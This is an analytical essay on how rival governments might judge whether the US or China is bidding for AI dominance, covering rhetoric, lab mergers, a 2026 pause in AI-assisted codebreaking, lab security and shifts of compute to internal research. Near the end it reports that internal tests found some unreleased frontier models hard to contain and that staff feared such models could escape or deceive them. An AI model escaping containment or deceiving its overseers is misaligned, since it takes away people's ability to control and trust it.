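In the foreword to his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Taken literally, this American aim comes close to the definition of a bid. At an event that month, he declared that America would win the AI race, as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reported.

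The plan itself was less dramatic. It encouraged American companies to distribute open versions of their models, which rivals could then copy, and did not mention AGI, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Dean Ball, who had worked on the plan in the White House, told the magazine that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was unlikely. Officials who thought that would not have been relying on one to put their country permanently ahead. A year later Trump still talked about AI as a contest, telling TIME (2026) that "we're winning against the world by a lot" and that he wanted to keep winning.

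China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 is more modest than the stated American aim. On official language alone, Beijing would have more reason to worry than Washington. But both governments use such statements to impress voters, officials or investors, and the statements are easy to make.

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI, called this the strongest language on the danger in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for anyone to slow down, and it may have been giving its own view rather than announcing a policy. Some Chinese readers also take the term translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a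 looser "intelligence burst".

The article weakens the argument that Washington can stay calm because Chinese leaders don't take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously and so can't be trying to start one. But a government trying to start one would have little reason to tell its own officials that the result might kill everyone, unless it hoped to make the Americans hesitate. The warning is probably mild evidence of caution. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's short account of the meeting gave little detail.

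### Is China racing towards AGI?

Many influential Americans believe that China is competing with the United States to reach AGI or superintelligence first. Axios reports this view among policy experts and industry leaders. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned in 2025 that China would win if the United States burdened its companies with unnecessary rules. Statements from some Chinese companies encourage this belief. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

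Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers instead want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and that this is the purpose of their "AI Plus" programme. In his view, Chinese industry as a whole focuses more on making models cheap to run, persuading people to use them and building them into machines.

CNAS took a position between these. It considered four interpretations of what is happening in China and concluded that the best description was a "messy" and still-changing mix of all four. It judged that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

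Considering companies and the state separately resolves part of the disagreement, since a laboratory's founder can want to build AGI while the minister who funds it wants robots. The remaining disagreement is about why the state has chosen the less ambitious goal. The Council on Foreign Relations describes China as following a different strategy "by choice or by necessity", and the evidence for necessity is strong. Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion on AI in three years, whereas four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A government that expected to lose a race for lack of compute would have good reason to say it was pursuing a different goal.

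If necessity is the main reason, China's aims could change as its supply of chips improves. Chan reported that Huawei expected to produce 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and that Chinese manufacturers hoped to increase their output of advanced wafers fivefold within two years. If chips became plentiful, Beijing's use of them would reveal more about its aims than it does now, while they are scarce.

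Proof that China was racing to AGI would not prove that it was making a bid for dominance. Its leaders could be hedging, as could the Americans who proposed their own AGI project in 2024.

### Would a single national project be a bid?

Ordering its leading laboratories to merge would be an obvious step for a government that wanted a decisive lead in AI as soon as possible. Top researchers and advanced chips are scarce, and competing companies waste some of both because each trains its own enormous model and hides discoveries that the others then have to make again. A merger could give the best team all the chips and let it use everything that anyone had learned.

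A merger would also end the competition that had made the country's AI companies good, and the government would probably lose some of their best engineers. Leaders who only wanted a prosperous AI industry would not accept those losses, so a merger is better evidence of a bid than a contract or a small shareholding.

But leaders might accept the drawbacks of state control for the sake of security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and attributes growing calls for government involvement to the danger of spying and sabotage. A single project would have fewer sites and people to protect. Leaders might also want state control for safety. A company that stops a worrying training run may lose its customers to a competitor that carries on, whereas a national project with no domestic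 competitors could stop without losing its lead, at least if the rival country was not too close behind.

This reply is strong enough that a merger alone should not convince anyone that a state is bidding for dominance. A merger would make a commercial motive unlikely, but the state might still be trying to prevent theft, improve safety or hedge. Those motives would not rule out a bid, however. *America's Superintelligence Project* also describes superintelligence as a source of "unmatched strategic advantage", so leaders who accepted its argument could sincerely want both to protect the technology and to dominate with it. Secrecy after a merger should not count as a second sign, since almost any merged project would be secret.

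Events just before the merger might help an analyst choose between the explanations. The Cairo Review lists developments that could push Washington towards much tighter control, such as a dangerously capable model, a major training run that officials heard about too late, or a Chinese breakthrough. Its list for Beijing includes a serious accident, a crisis over Taiwan and evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold. A merger soon after one of these events would be fairly easy to explain without a bid, and much easier than one after a year without them. However, an ambitious government could wait for an accident and use it as an excuse.

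Which country merges its laboratories first also matters. If Washington did so to keep out spies, Beijing might see a bid and merge its own in response. Beijing would probably do this whatever its aims, so its merger would be much weaker evidence of a bid than Washington's, even though it would look to American analysts like confirmation that China was seeking dominance. There might be no bid in either country.

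## Do classified research and tighter security signal a bid?

A government bidding for AI dominance would want to keep its best results from its rivals, so its laboratories would probably publish less and tighten their security. But laboratories have plenty of reasons to do both even if no government tells them to.

### Four causes of silence

When papers on a subject stop appearing, outsiders can't tell why from the gap alone. A company may keep a method to itself because competitors would copy it. Researchers may hold back a result they think is dangerous, as physicists did with nuclear fission in 1940. Officials may ask a laboratory to keep quiet without clear power to require it. Or a government may classify the work, so that anyone who shows it to a person without a security clearance risks prison.

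Classifying a private company's research would be unusual in the United States, because the ordinary secrecy rules cover only information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produces for it. The main exception is nuclear weapon designs, which American law treats as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them. An analyst in Beijing who learned that Washington had classified an AI company's results could infer that the company had a government contract, or that officials had found a new legal power. The analyst still wouldn't know what the results were for, because governments also classify how they defend their own networks.

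A government's request to a company is easier to make and harder to detect. It also leaves the company some freedom to refuse, so a rival that hears of the request can't be sure how much control the government has.

### How much laboratories still publish

Flerov noticed the missing uranium papers because physicists had been publishing so many. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. If papers on a subject come out independently of one another, at an average of r a month, the probability of seeing none for n months is:

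P(no papers in n months) = e^(−rn)

If papers came out independently of one another, a laboratory that averages four a month would have only about 1 chance in 160,000 of going three months without one. For a laboratory that averages one paper every four months, the chance would be 47%, so three months without a paper would mean almost nothing. In practice, companies time papers around conferences and product launches, which makes long gaps more common than these figures suggest. Even a gap too long to be chance could result from a commercial decision.

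American frontier laboratories already publish little about how they train their models. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was making its researchers wait six months before publishing strategically important papers on generative AI. An analyst in Beijing would hardly notice if either company stopped describing its training methods altogether.

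DeepSeek has been more open. It described how it trained R1 in a paper that Nature published in September 2025. U.S. analysts would therefore have more reason to be curious if DeepSeek stopped publishing its methods, though the company might only be trying to keep competitors from copying its work, as OpenAI did.

The laboratories publish far more about other subjects, including safety tests and, lately, mathematics. Until the autumn of 2026 this openness extended to codebreaking.

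### The pause in cryptography research

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private, from bank passwords to military orders. In July 2026 the American laboratory Anthropic openly published two cryptographic attacks that a Claude model had helped its researchers find. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that seriously weakened HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and another on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

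That summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), at least three leading laboratories also told the US government in private that they had made much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause.

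According to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic's cryptography work had been on hold since October, Google's had mostly stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused its work too. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

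The public heard about the discoveries on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a joint statement by three US government bodies that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did not create an immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) points out that the NSA did not say which existing systems were weak or what the companies had found.

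Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not mention a pause.

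By then the NSA had shown AI companies possible rules. Reuters reported that these would require security clearances for industry staff doing sensitive cryptography work and give the agency the first look at any significant codebreaking result. It was unclear whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. Over about two months, an analyst abroad could have seen the companies withhold results, stop work at an agency's request and face something close to classification. Commercial motives explain little of this, since an AI company has few customers for a secret attack on encryption, and publishing such attacks had earlier brought publicity.

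### Responsible disclosure or a codebreaking advantage?

Much of the evidence fits the usual practice of responsible disclosure, in which people who find a flaw in a system that others rely on tell those who can fix it and wait before telling everyone else. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies joined the American call to upgrade. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

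The warning also reached China, where Beijing Daily (北京日报) reported the "major threat" to widely used encryption a day after the American announcement, in *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026). An agency that hoped to read foreign messages for years would want foreigners to keep their old encryption, so publicly urging everyone to replace it is fairly good evidence against such a plan.

Upgrading encryption protects only future messages. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. They can store these and read them later if a way to decrypt them becomes available. The NSA could presumably do the same to its adversaries. A Chinese ministry that changed its encryption in 2027 would still have to worry about anything the Americans copied in 2026.

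An analyst in Beijing could find other support for the less friendly interpretation. Codebreaking is one of the main jobs of the agency asking for the first look at results. Because the companies refuse to give dates, China can't work out how long Americans have known about the weaknesses. Official language would not reassure the analyst either. The NSA and its partners began their joint statement by recalling that the United States "has long led the world" in advanced technology. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence promising to ensure "America's leadership" in these technologies. Officials often talk like this, so it should count for little, but Beijing would probably give it some weight.

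Anthropic's choice of what to publish fits both interpretations. On 30 November it released findings about lattice cryptography, a leading basis for the new post-quantum methods. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that the company had first shared them privately. These findings posed no practical threat to systems in use, whereas the unpublished ones concerned cryptography that people depend on now. A responsible company would make the same choice, and so would one helping the government hoard useful findings, because an attack that works on current systems is both dangerous to publish and valuable to a codebreaker.

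Both interpretations could be true, as they were when IBM designed a cipher in the 1970s that became a US government standard. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in 1994 that the team had known since 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful form of attack. They strengthened the cipher against it, then kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA, partly because publishing it would have reduced the American lead over other countries in cryptography. The public got a stronger cipher, and the NSA kept an advantage. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the technique around 1990.

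Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomed closer coordination between laboratories and security agencies. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography became trustworthy because people kept trying to break it in the open, and that nobody can assume mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Americans stop looking for weaknesses, others may find them first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

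The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The IBM case shows that a government can sometimes keep one for about 16 years, but that would be much harder now that capable AI models are available in several countries. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers in Finland and China who used Chinese models to help find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to resist future computers. The weaknesses the Americans are hiding concern older cryptography, so this does not show that Chinese models could find them. But Goldwasser is probably right that a pause would gain months rather than decades.

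Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument approvingly in their joint statement, although both had reportedly stopped the research she wanted to continue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". An observer might conclude that the companies were not entirely free to choose, or that they agreed with the government and disliked the delay.

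### Facts that would separate the two

It would be most useful to know whether the research stopped or moved. Under responsible disclosure, a small team might continue in order to learn how bad the weaknesses are and check the replacements. If the agency wanted to exploit the weaknesses, its codebreakers would continue the research with the laboratories' models and a great deal of compute, since the companies thought compute was what they needed to finish the job. The small coordinating team would look the same from outside in both cases, but an insider could easily tell the difference by seeing whether it was testing defences or decrypting stored messages.

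Knowing who receives the details would also help. Some of the people who have to repair the affected software live in countries that are neither allies nor rivals of the United States. The American advantage shrinks if they learn enough to repair it, but suspicion would be reasonable if only American agencies and their contractors learn that much. Reuters' sources described the worrying possibility that some foreign cryptographers would find that the government had classified their own work and barred them from seeing it.

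Finally, companies that withhold attacks under responsible disclosure should eventually publish them. They could do so with little risk once most important systems have moved to new methods, and outsiders could then check at least some of the story. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. If the companies still hadn't published the attacks years after the upgrade, responsible disclosure would no longer explain their silence.

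U.S. officials face a similar question about China. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to tell a government ministry about security flaws in their products within 48 hours of learning of them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the state might be using these reports to stockpile flaws for attacks. The NSA's proposed first look at cryptographic results covers a narrower subject but raises much the same suspicion. Analysts who take the Chinese rule as evidence of hostile intent should ask why they would excuse the American proposal.

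Even the worst interpretation of the December case falls short of a bid for dominance. Reading a rival's secrets for a few years would be a huge advantage, but the rival could change its encryption, and the US government has publicly advised everyone to do so. A codebreaking agency would also want to control such discoveries under almost any government. The US government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s, long before advanced AI. Suppose officials would ask for a pause like this one in 90% of cases where there is a bid and 70% of cases where there isn't (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, so a 5% chance of a bid would rise to just over 6%.

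### Locking down the laboratory

Laboratories can make themselves harder to spy on in several ways. They can keep fewer copies of a model's weights and move them to networks with no internet connection. They can use compartmented access, so employees see only the parts of a project they need for their work. They can also vet staff, and employers or governments can restrict where researchers travel.

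American companies have given at least three reasons for such measures, one of which was theft. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026. After a public case like that, any laboratory would have reason to investigate its staff more carefully.

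Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 because of a commitment it had already published. It had promised stronger protection for any model that might seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. The new measures included limits on how quickly data could leave its systems, which would make it harder to steal the model's weights, which are a very large file. A rival who had read the commitment could have predicted roughly what the company would do.

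Laboratories also tighten security to prevent others from copying their models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, without needing that model's weights. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sped up a security overhaul after accusing DeepSeek of doing this. OpenAI kept some technology on computers isolated from other networks, introduced fingerprint checks and limited which employees could discuss new projects. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying models on an industrial scale. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports Beijing's denial. The laboratories' belief that they are being copied would explain the American measures even if the accusation were wrong.

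Fear of misuse can also lead companies to restrict access. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had crossed a "critical" threshold for cyber abilities and that it would at first limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In November, Anthropic said that improving security was one reason for delaying the training of its next model.

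Some of the best-known Chinese measures concern foreign travel by people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might have them detained as bargaining chips. (Canada had arrested a senior Huawei executive at America's request in 2018.) Soon afterwards The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because their passports had been taken away.

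China has since had more reasons to tighten security. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, although he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen listed threats to China's political system and ideology first. A laboratory that obeyed him might increase its security partly to keep out the Americans and partly to stop Chinese citizens from spreading rumours. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that Beijing also worries about AI agents acting without oversight.

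A company that wants to stop its own AI agents from breaking into other people's systems may test them on a network with no outside connections, monitor everything they do and let only a few employees give them instructions. Satellite images or information from a supplier could not easily show whether the company had sealed the building to keep out spies or to contain the model.

Travel limits are easier to interpret if analysts know what is normal in each country. Many Chinese officials and employees of state companies already have to hand in their passports, so extending the practice to AI researchers would be much less surprising than an American order that stopped private researchers from going abroad. But people with American security clearances already have to report foreign travel. If Washington required clearances for AI cryptographers, vetting, secrecy and travel rules would soon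 arrive together, and analysts should treat them as results of one decision.

### Advice that looks like a warning sign

Outside experts urge the laboratories to adopt many of these measures. A 2024 RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, recommended that companies store weights on a small number of closely watched systems, reduce the number of people with access and guard against disloyal employees. The highest of its five security levels is meant to withstand the most capable governments and would require networks completely isolated from the outside world. The report *America's Superintelligence Project* also calls for strong protection.

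A company that followed all this advice would have guarded buildings, vetted staff, isolated computers and teams that could not talk to one another. To the Chinese government, it would look a lot like a secret weapons laboratory. But the advice is sound, because criminals, terrorists and foreign governments could all misuse a stolen model. A company would be irresponsible to leave its weights poorly protected just to reassure a rival.

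Strong security therefore becomes weaker evidence of a bid as more laboratories take the advice, but its absence is still useful evidence against one. A government that expected an AI model to give it lasting power over its rivals would be unlikely to leave the weights where those rivals could copy them. If an analyst found that a laboratory's best model was stored on an ordinary company network, and that hundreds of people could download it, this would be fairly good evidence against a bid. The evidence would be stronger if the government knew about the problem and had done nothing.

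Tighter security can also hide evidence that would reassure a rival. When a laboratory closes an outside connection, foreign spies lose sight of its harmless work as well as its dangerous work, and their spying may be why the laboratory closed it.

### What would make either sign more telling

A sudden lockdown with no public cause deserves more attention than one that follows a theft, an accident or a new safety commitment. But the cryptography case shows how easily this test could mislead. Anthropic had reportedly paused by October, and Washington did not announce the discoveries until December. An analyst who learned of the pause in early November would have seen no stated reason for it, although there was a good one. The analyst would have had some clues, because Anthropic had published its July attacks and *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had argued in September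 that AI might break public-key encryption, which protects messages and web browsing. Analysts should allow a few months for a private cause to become public, if they can wait that long.

It is often easier to ask whether a measure suits the danger that supposedly justifies it. The examples below are educated guesses.

| Stated danger | Measures that suit it | A measure that would need another explanation |
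|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Fewer copies, isolated networks, vetting | Excluding safety inspectors who already have clearances |
| Copying through outputs | Checks on customers, limits on bulk use | Isolating the network used for training |
| Misuse by customers | Filters, access for trusted testers only | Travel limits on researchers |
| Agents breaking out | Isolated test networks, close monitoring | Stopping safety teams from comparing results |
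| Leaks by travelling staff | Travel limits, rules on what staff may discuss | Withdrawing a model from domestic customers |

If OpenAI's 2025 security overhaul was meant only to prevent distillation, part of it doesn't fit that purpose, because fingerprint checks don't stop a customer from recording a model's answers. The mismatch has an innocent explanation, since a company that discovers one weakness often looks for others and fixes those too. A measure that goes beyond its stated purpose is therefore only a reason to investigate further.

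A gap in a company's publishing on one subject can be more informative than a general decline. A company protecting its profits might publish less about everything it sells, but one that stops publishing on a single topic while still publishing freely on others has probably found something there. For a dominance bid, the most worrying topic would be AI that improves AI, but this is also the research that companies have the strongest commercial reason to keep secret. A gap in a field with little commercial value, such as codebreaking, is easier to interpret.

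It would be even more striking if several competitors stopped publishing on the same subject at about the same time. Each might want to hide its own discoveries, but they would be unlikely to choose the same month unless something had happened to all of them. In the cryptography case, an analyst who noticed three American companies stopping within a short period could have guessed correctly that the government was involved. But missing papers would have revealed this too slowly, because research can take months to appear. Anthropic was still publishing cryptography at the end of November, well after its reported pause began. Foreign governments could read about the pause in the news long before they could have noticed a gap in the journals.

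## Does moving computing power to internal use signal a bid?

A laboratory can keep its results secret, but its research still uses chips that could have been earning money. If it turns away paying customers to free chips for its own use, a rival government may conclude that the laboratory, or the state behind it, now values its lead more than its income.

This indicator looks strong because moving computing power away from customers would sacrifice a lot of revenue, while boasting about winning the AI race costs nothing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year went to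 serving customers. If the same was true of the second quarter, each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in more than six dollars. If a company with that revenue moved five-eighths of the chips serving customers to internal use, it would lose about $7 billion in revenue a quarter, assuming sales fell in proportion.

The chips would also be useful in a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them, because a large group of tireless AI agents could rival a skilled workforce. If ten chips could run one AI researcher around the clock (an invented figure), moving 250,000 chips from customer use to internal use would add 25,000 AI researchers.

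### How laboratories normally divide their chips

To judge whether a shift is unusual, an analyst needs to know how AI companies usually divide computing power between internal and external use. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, and from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

Epoch AI cites press reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Epoch AI elsewhere puts research and training together at about $5 billion, which would make the users' share a little smaller. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and training and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending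 at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers.

| Laboratory and period | Share of compute that served customers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26–31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Less than a third |

Laboratories normally use most of their chips themselves, and the customers' share can change by 20 percentage points in a year. A fall to 15% would be outside this range. But this base rate rests on only four figures from two American companies. The Anthropic figures come partly from press reports and partly from a legal filing, so some of the apparent fall may be due to differences in accounting.

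The share of compute that serves customers can also fall without any customer losing service. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that, or up to $2.9 billion, went to serving customers. The company may therefore have spent as much on customers in those six months as in all of 2025, while spending even more on research. Analysts should check whether the amount of compute serving customers has fallen, because a falling share may only mean that the company is growing.

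None of these figures shows internal deployment separately. "Research and development" covers experiments, training runs and, presumably, AI agents that write code or design the next model, and the agents matter most for a bid. Analysts can't estimate the agents' share by subtracting the compute that went into released models. Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a small fraction of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, so most of it went to work that outsiders don't see.

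### A laboratory with a million chips

Suppose a laboratory has one million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of measurement. (Epoch estimated that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million at the end of 2025.) Customers use 40% of the chips, or 400,000. The laboratory then cuts the customers' share to 15%, or 150,000, and its own use rises from 600,000 chips to 850,000.

Someone watching the electricity supply would probably miss a shift to internal use. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply that each H100 in a data centre needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so a million of them need up to 1.45 gigawatts. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the chips draw an average of 70% of their maximum when they serve customers and 85% when they do research. The shift would then raise the laboratory's consumption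 from 1.15 gigawatts to 1.20, or less than 5%. That rise is much smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's power capacity, which ran from 1.4 to 2.3 gigawatts even where OpenAI had published its own figure.

Customers would be a better source of information. Anyone with a subscription can see a laboratory's weekly usage limits, prices and waiting times, and a foreign government could easily pay for a few hundred accounts. If the laboratory tightened its limits, raised its prices and delayed its next release while its data centres stayed just as busy, an outsider could reasonably guess that it was keeping more compute for itself.

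This method can miss a real shift to internal use or suggest one that hasn't happened. A laboratory that found a way to run its models on three-eighths as many chips could cut the share of its computing power that serves customers from 40% to 15% without any customer noticing. It could also free up chips by quietly giving customers a smaller model. Conversely, a company might raise its prices just because people were willing to pay more.

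Contracts to sell models are more useful to an analyst than contracts to buy compute. Forlini reports that Anthropic's main compute contracts last between one and 20 years, so a laboratory could keep paying the same suppliers while changing how it used the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. A developer may not control those chips. The imaginary laboratory could reduce the share of compute serving customers to 15% by cutting off most of its direct customers, but to go much lower it might have to end its sales through the cloud companies, which many businesses would notice at once.

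### Ordinary reasons for the same shift

If the cut is real, the laboratory may be about to launch a product. Epoch AI's figures suggest that final training runs took about 12% of MiniMax's research compute in 2025, excluding one family of models, and a similar share of OpenAI's. For the imaginary laboratory, 12% of a year's research compute would occupy about 290,000 chips for three months. If it did all its final training in one quarter, it might well move 250,000 chips from serving customers to training. It would have to move them back after the launch, because a successful new model needs chips to serve its users. A launch can therefore explain a cut that lasts a few months, but it becomes a less plausible explanation if the cut lasts longer.

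A chip shortage could last longer. Anthropic rents most of its compute from companies that also compete with it, and it warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A laboratory that lost some of its supply might keep its research going and limit how much computing power customers can use. It should then be trying to rent chips wherever it can, and other laboratories would probably be raising their prices too. If the laboratory had turned down spare capacity or was renting out its own, an analyst could reject a shortage as the explanation. That explanation would be harder to reject in China, where American export controls make shortages common.

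Safety testing explains a delayed release much better than it explains the missing chips. Testers need some compute, but probably far fewer than 250,000 chips for months. A company worried about the safety of its new model can keep selling the old one, and customers' usage limits should not change. If the new model is late and the old one has also become scarce, safety testing explains only the delay.

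Automated AI research is the remaining and most difficult case, because a bid would depend on it and so does at least one company's business plan. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, describes the core of Anthropic's plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this and moves computing power to internal research would be giving up current sales to protect future ones. Companies often make investments like that, and this one would need the same chips for as long as a bid would.

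Waiting helps rule out some of these explanations, but not all of them. In an example with invented numbers, a deep cut in computing power for customers begins in 60% of bids and 20% of other cases. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the cut raises a 5% chance of a bid to about 14%. Nine months later, the cut is still in force in 55% of bids but only 4% of other cases, because launches have happened and shortages have eased. The ratio is now nearly 14, and the chance of a bid is about 42%. But if commercial laboratories routinely gave most of their chips to AI researchers, the 4% might become 20%, and the chance of a bid after nine months would be only about 13%. A government that waits also gives its rival nine more months of research, which could matter a great deal if AI research speeds up.

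An analyst would want to know who was covering the $7 billion a quarter in lost sales, because a government that quietly replaced the money would reveal a good deal about its own interest. Private money could cover the loss for some time, though. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough for more than four years of such losses if nothing else changed. Its spending is unlikely to stay the same, since Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. If a laboratory kept taking such losses for years, an analyst should look hard for a state behind it, but a single bad quarter would not prove that a state was involved.

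### The models that stayed inside

Since April 2026, American laboratories have kept several of their strongest models for internal use or released them to only a few users. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that spring, and OpenAI later withheld Astra's most dangerous cyber abilities from ordinary customers.

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold, according to more than two dozen sources who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, and internal tests had found them difficult or impossible to contain. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

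An analyst in Beijing would have found most of the signs on an indicator list in that one article. The best models were staying in-house and improving quickly at AI research, and employees were talking about making the arrangement permanent. But the sources were describing their fears to a journalist. They also worried that executives would put profits ahead of safety by releasing the models, which is nearly the opposite of what an analyst looking for a bid would expect.

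The companies have not hidden how capable these models are, either. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Before Mythos Preview was released, Anthropic reported a 52-fold speed-up for the model in a code-optimisation test, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses the result. A state that wanted to surprise its rivals would presumably have asked the company to keep such results quiet. It might have allowed their publication if it wanted to intimidate those rivals, but it would then have lost some of the surprise.

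Even so, as with the codebreaking discoveries, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is withholding a model because it is dangerous or because it is valuable.

An analyst could ask whether the restrictions apply inside the laboratory too. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good safety principle and also a useful test. A company that fears only what its customers might do with a model can sensibly use it internally as much as it likes, but one that fears the model will escape or deceive its own staff should be cautious about using it at all. A laboratory that claimed to fear escape or deception while running the model day and night on AI research would need to explain why.

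By this test, Anthropic's measures of November 2026 are mildly reassuring. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

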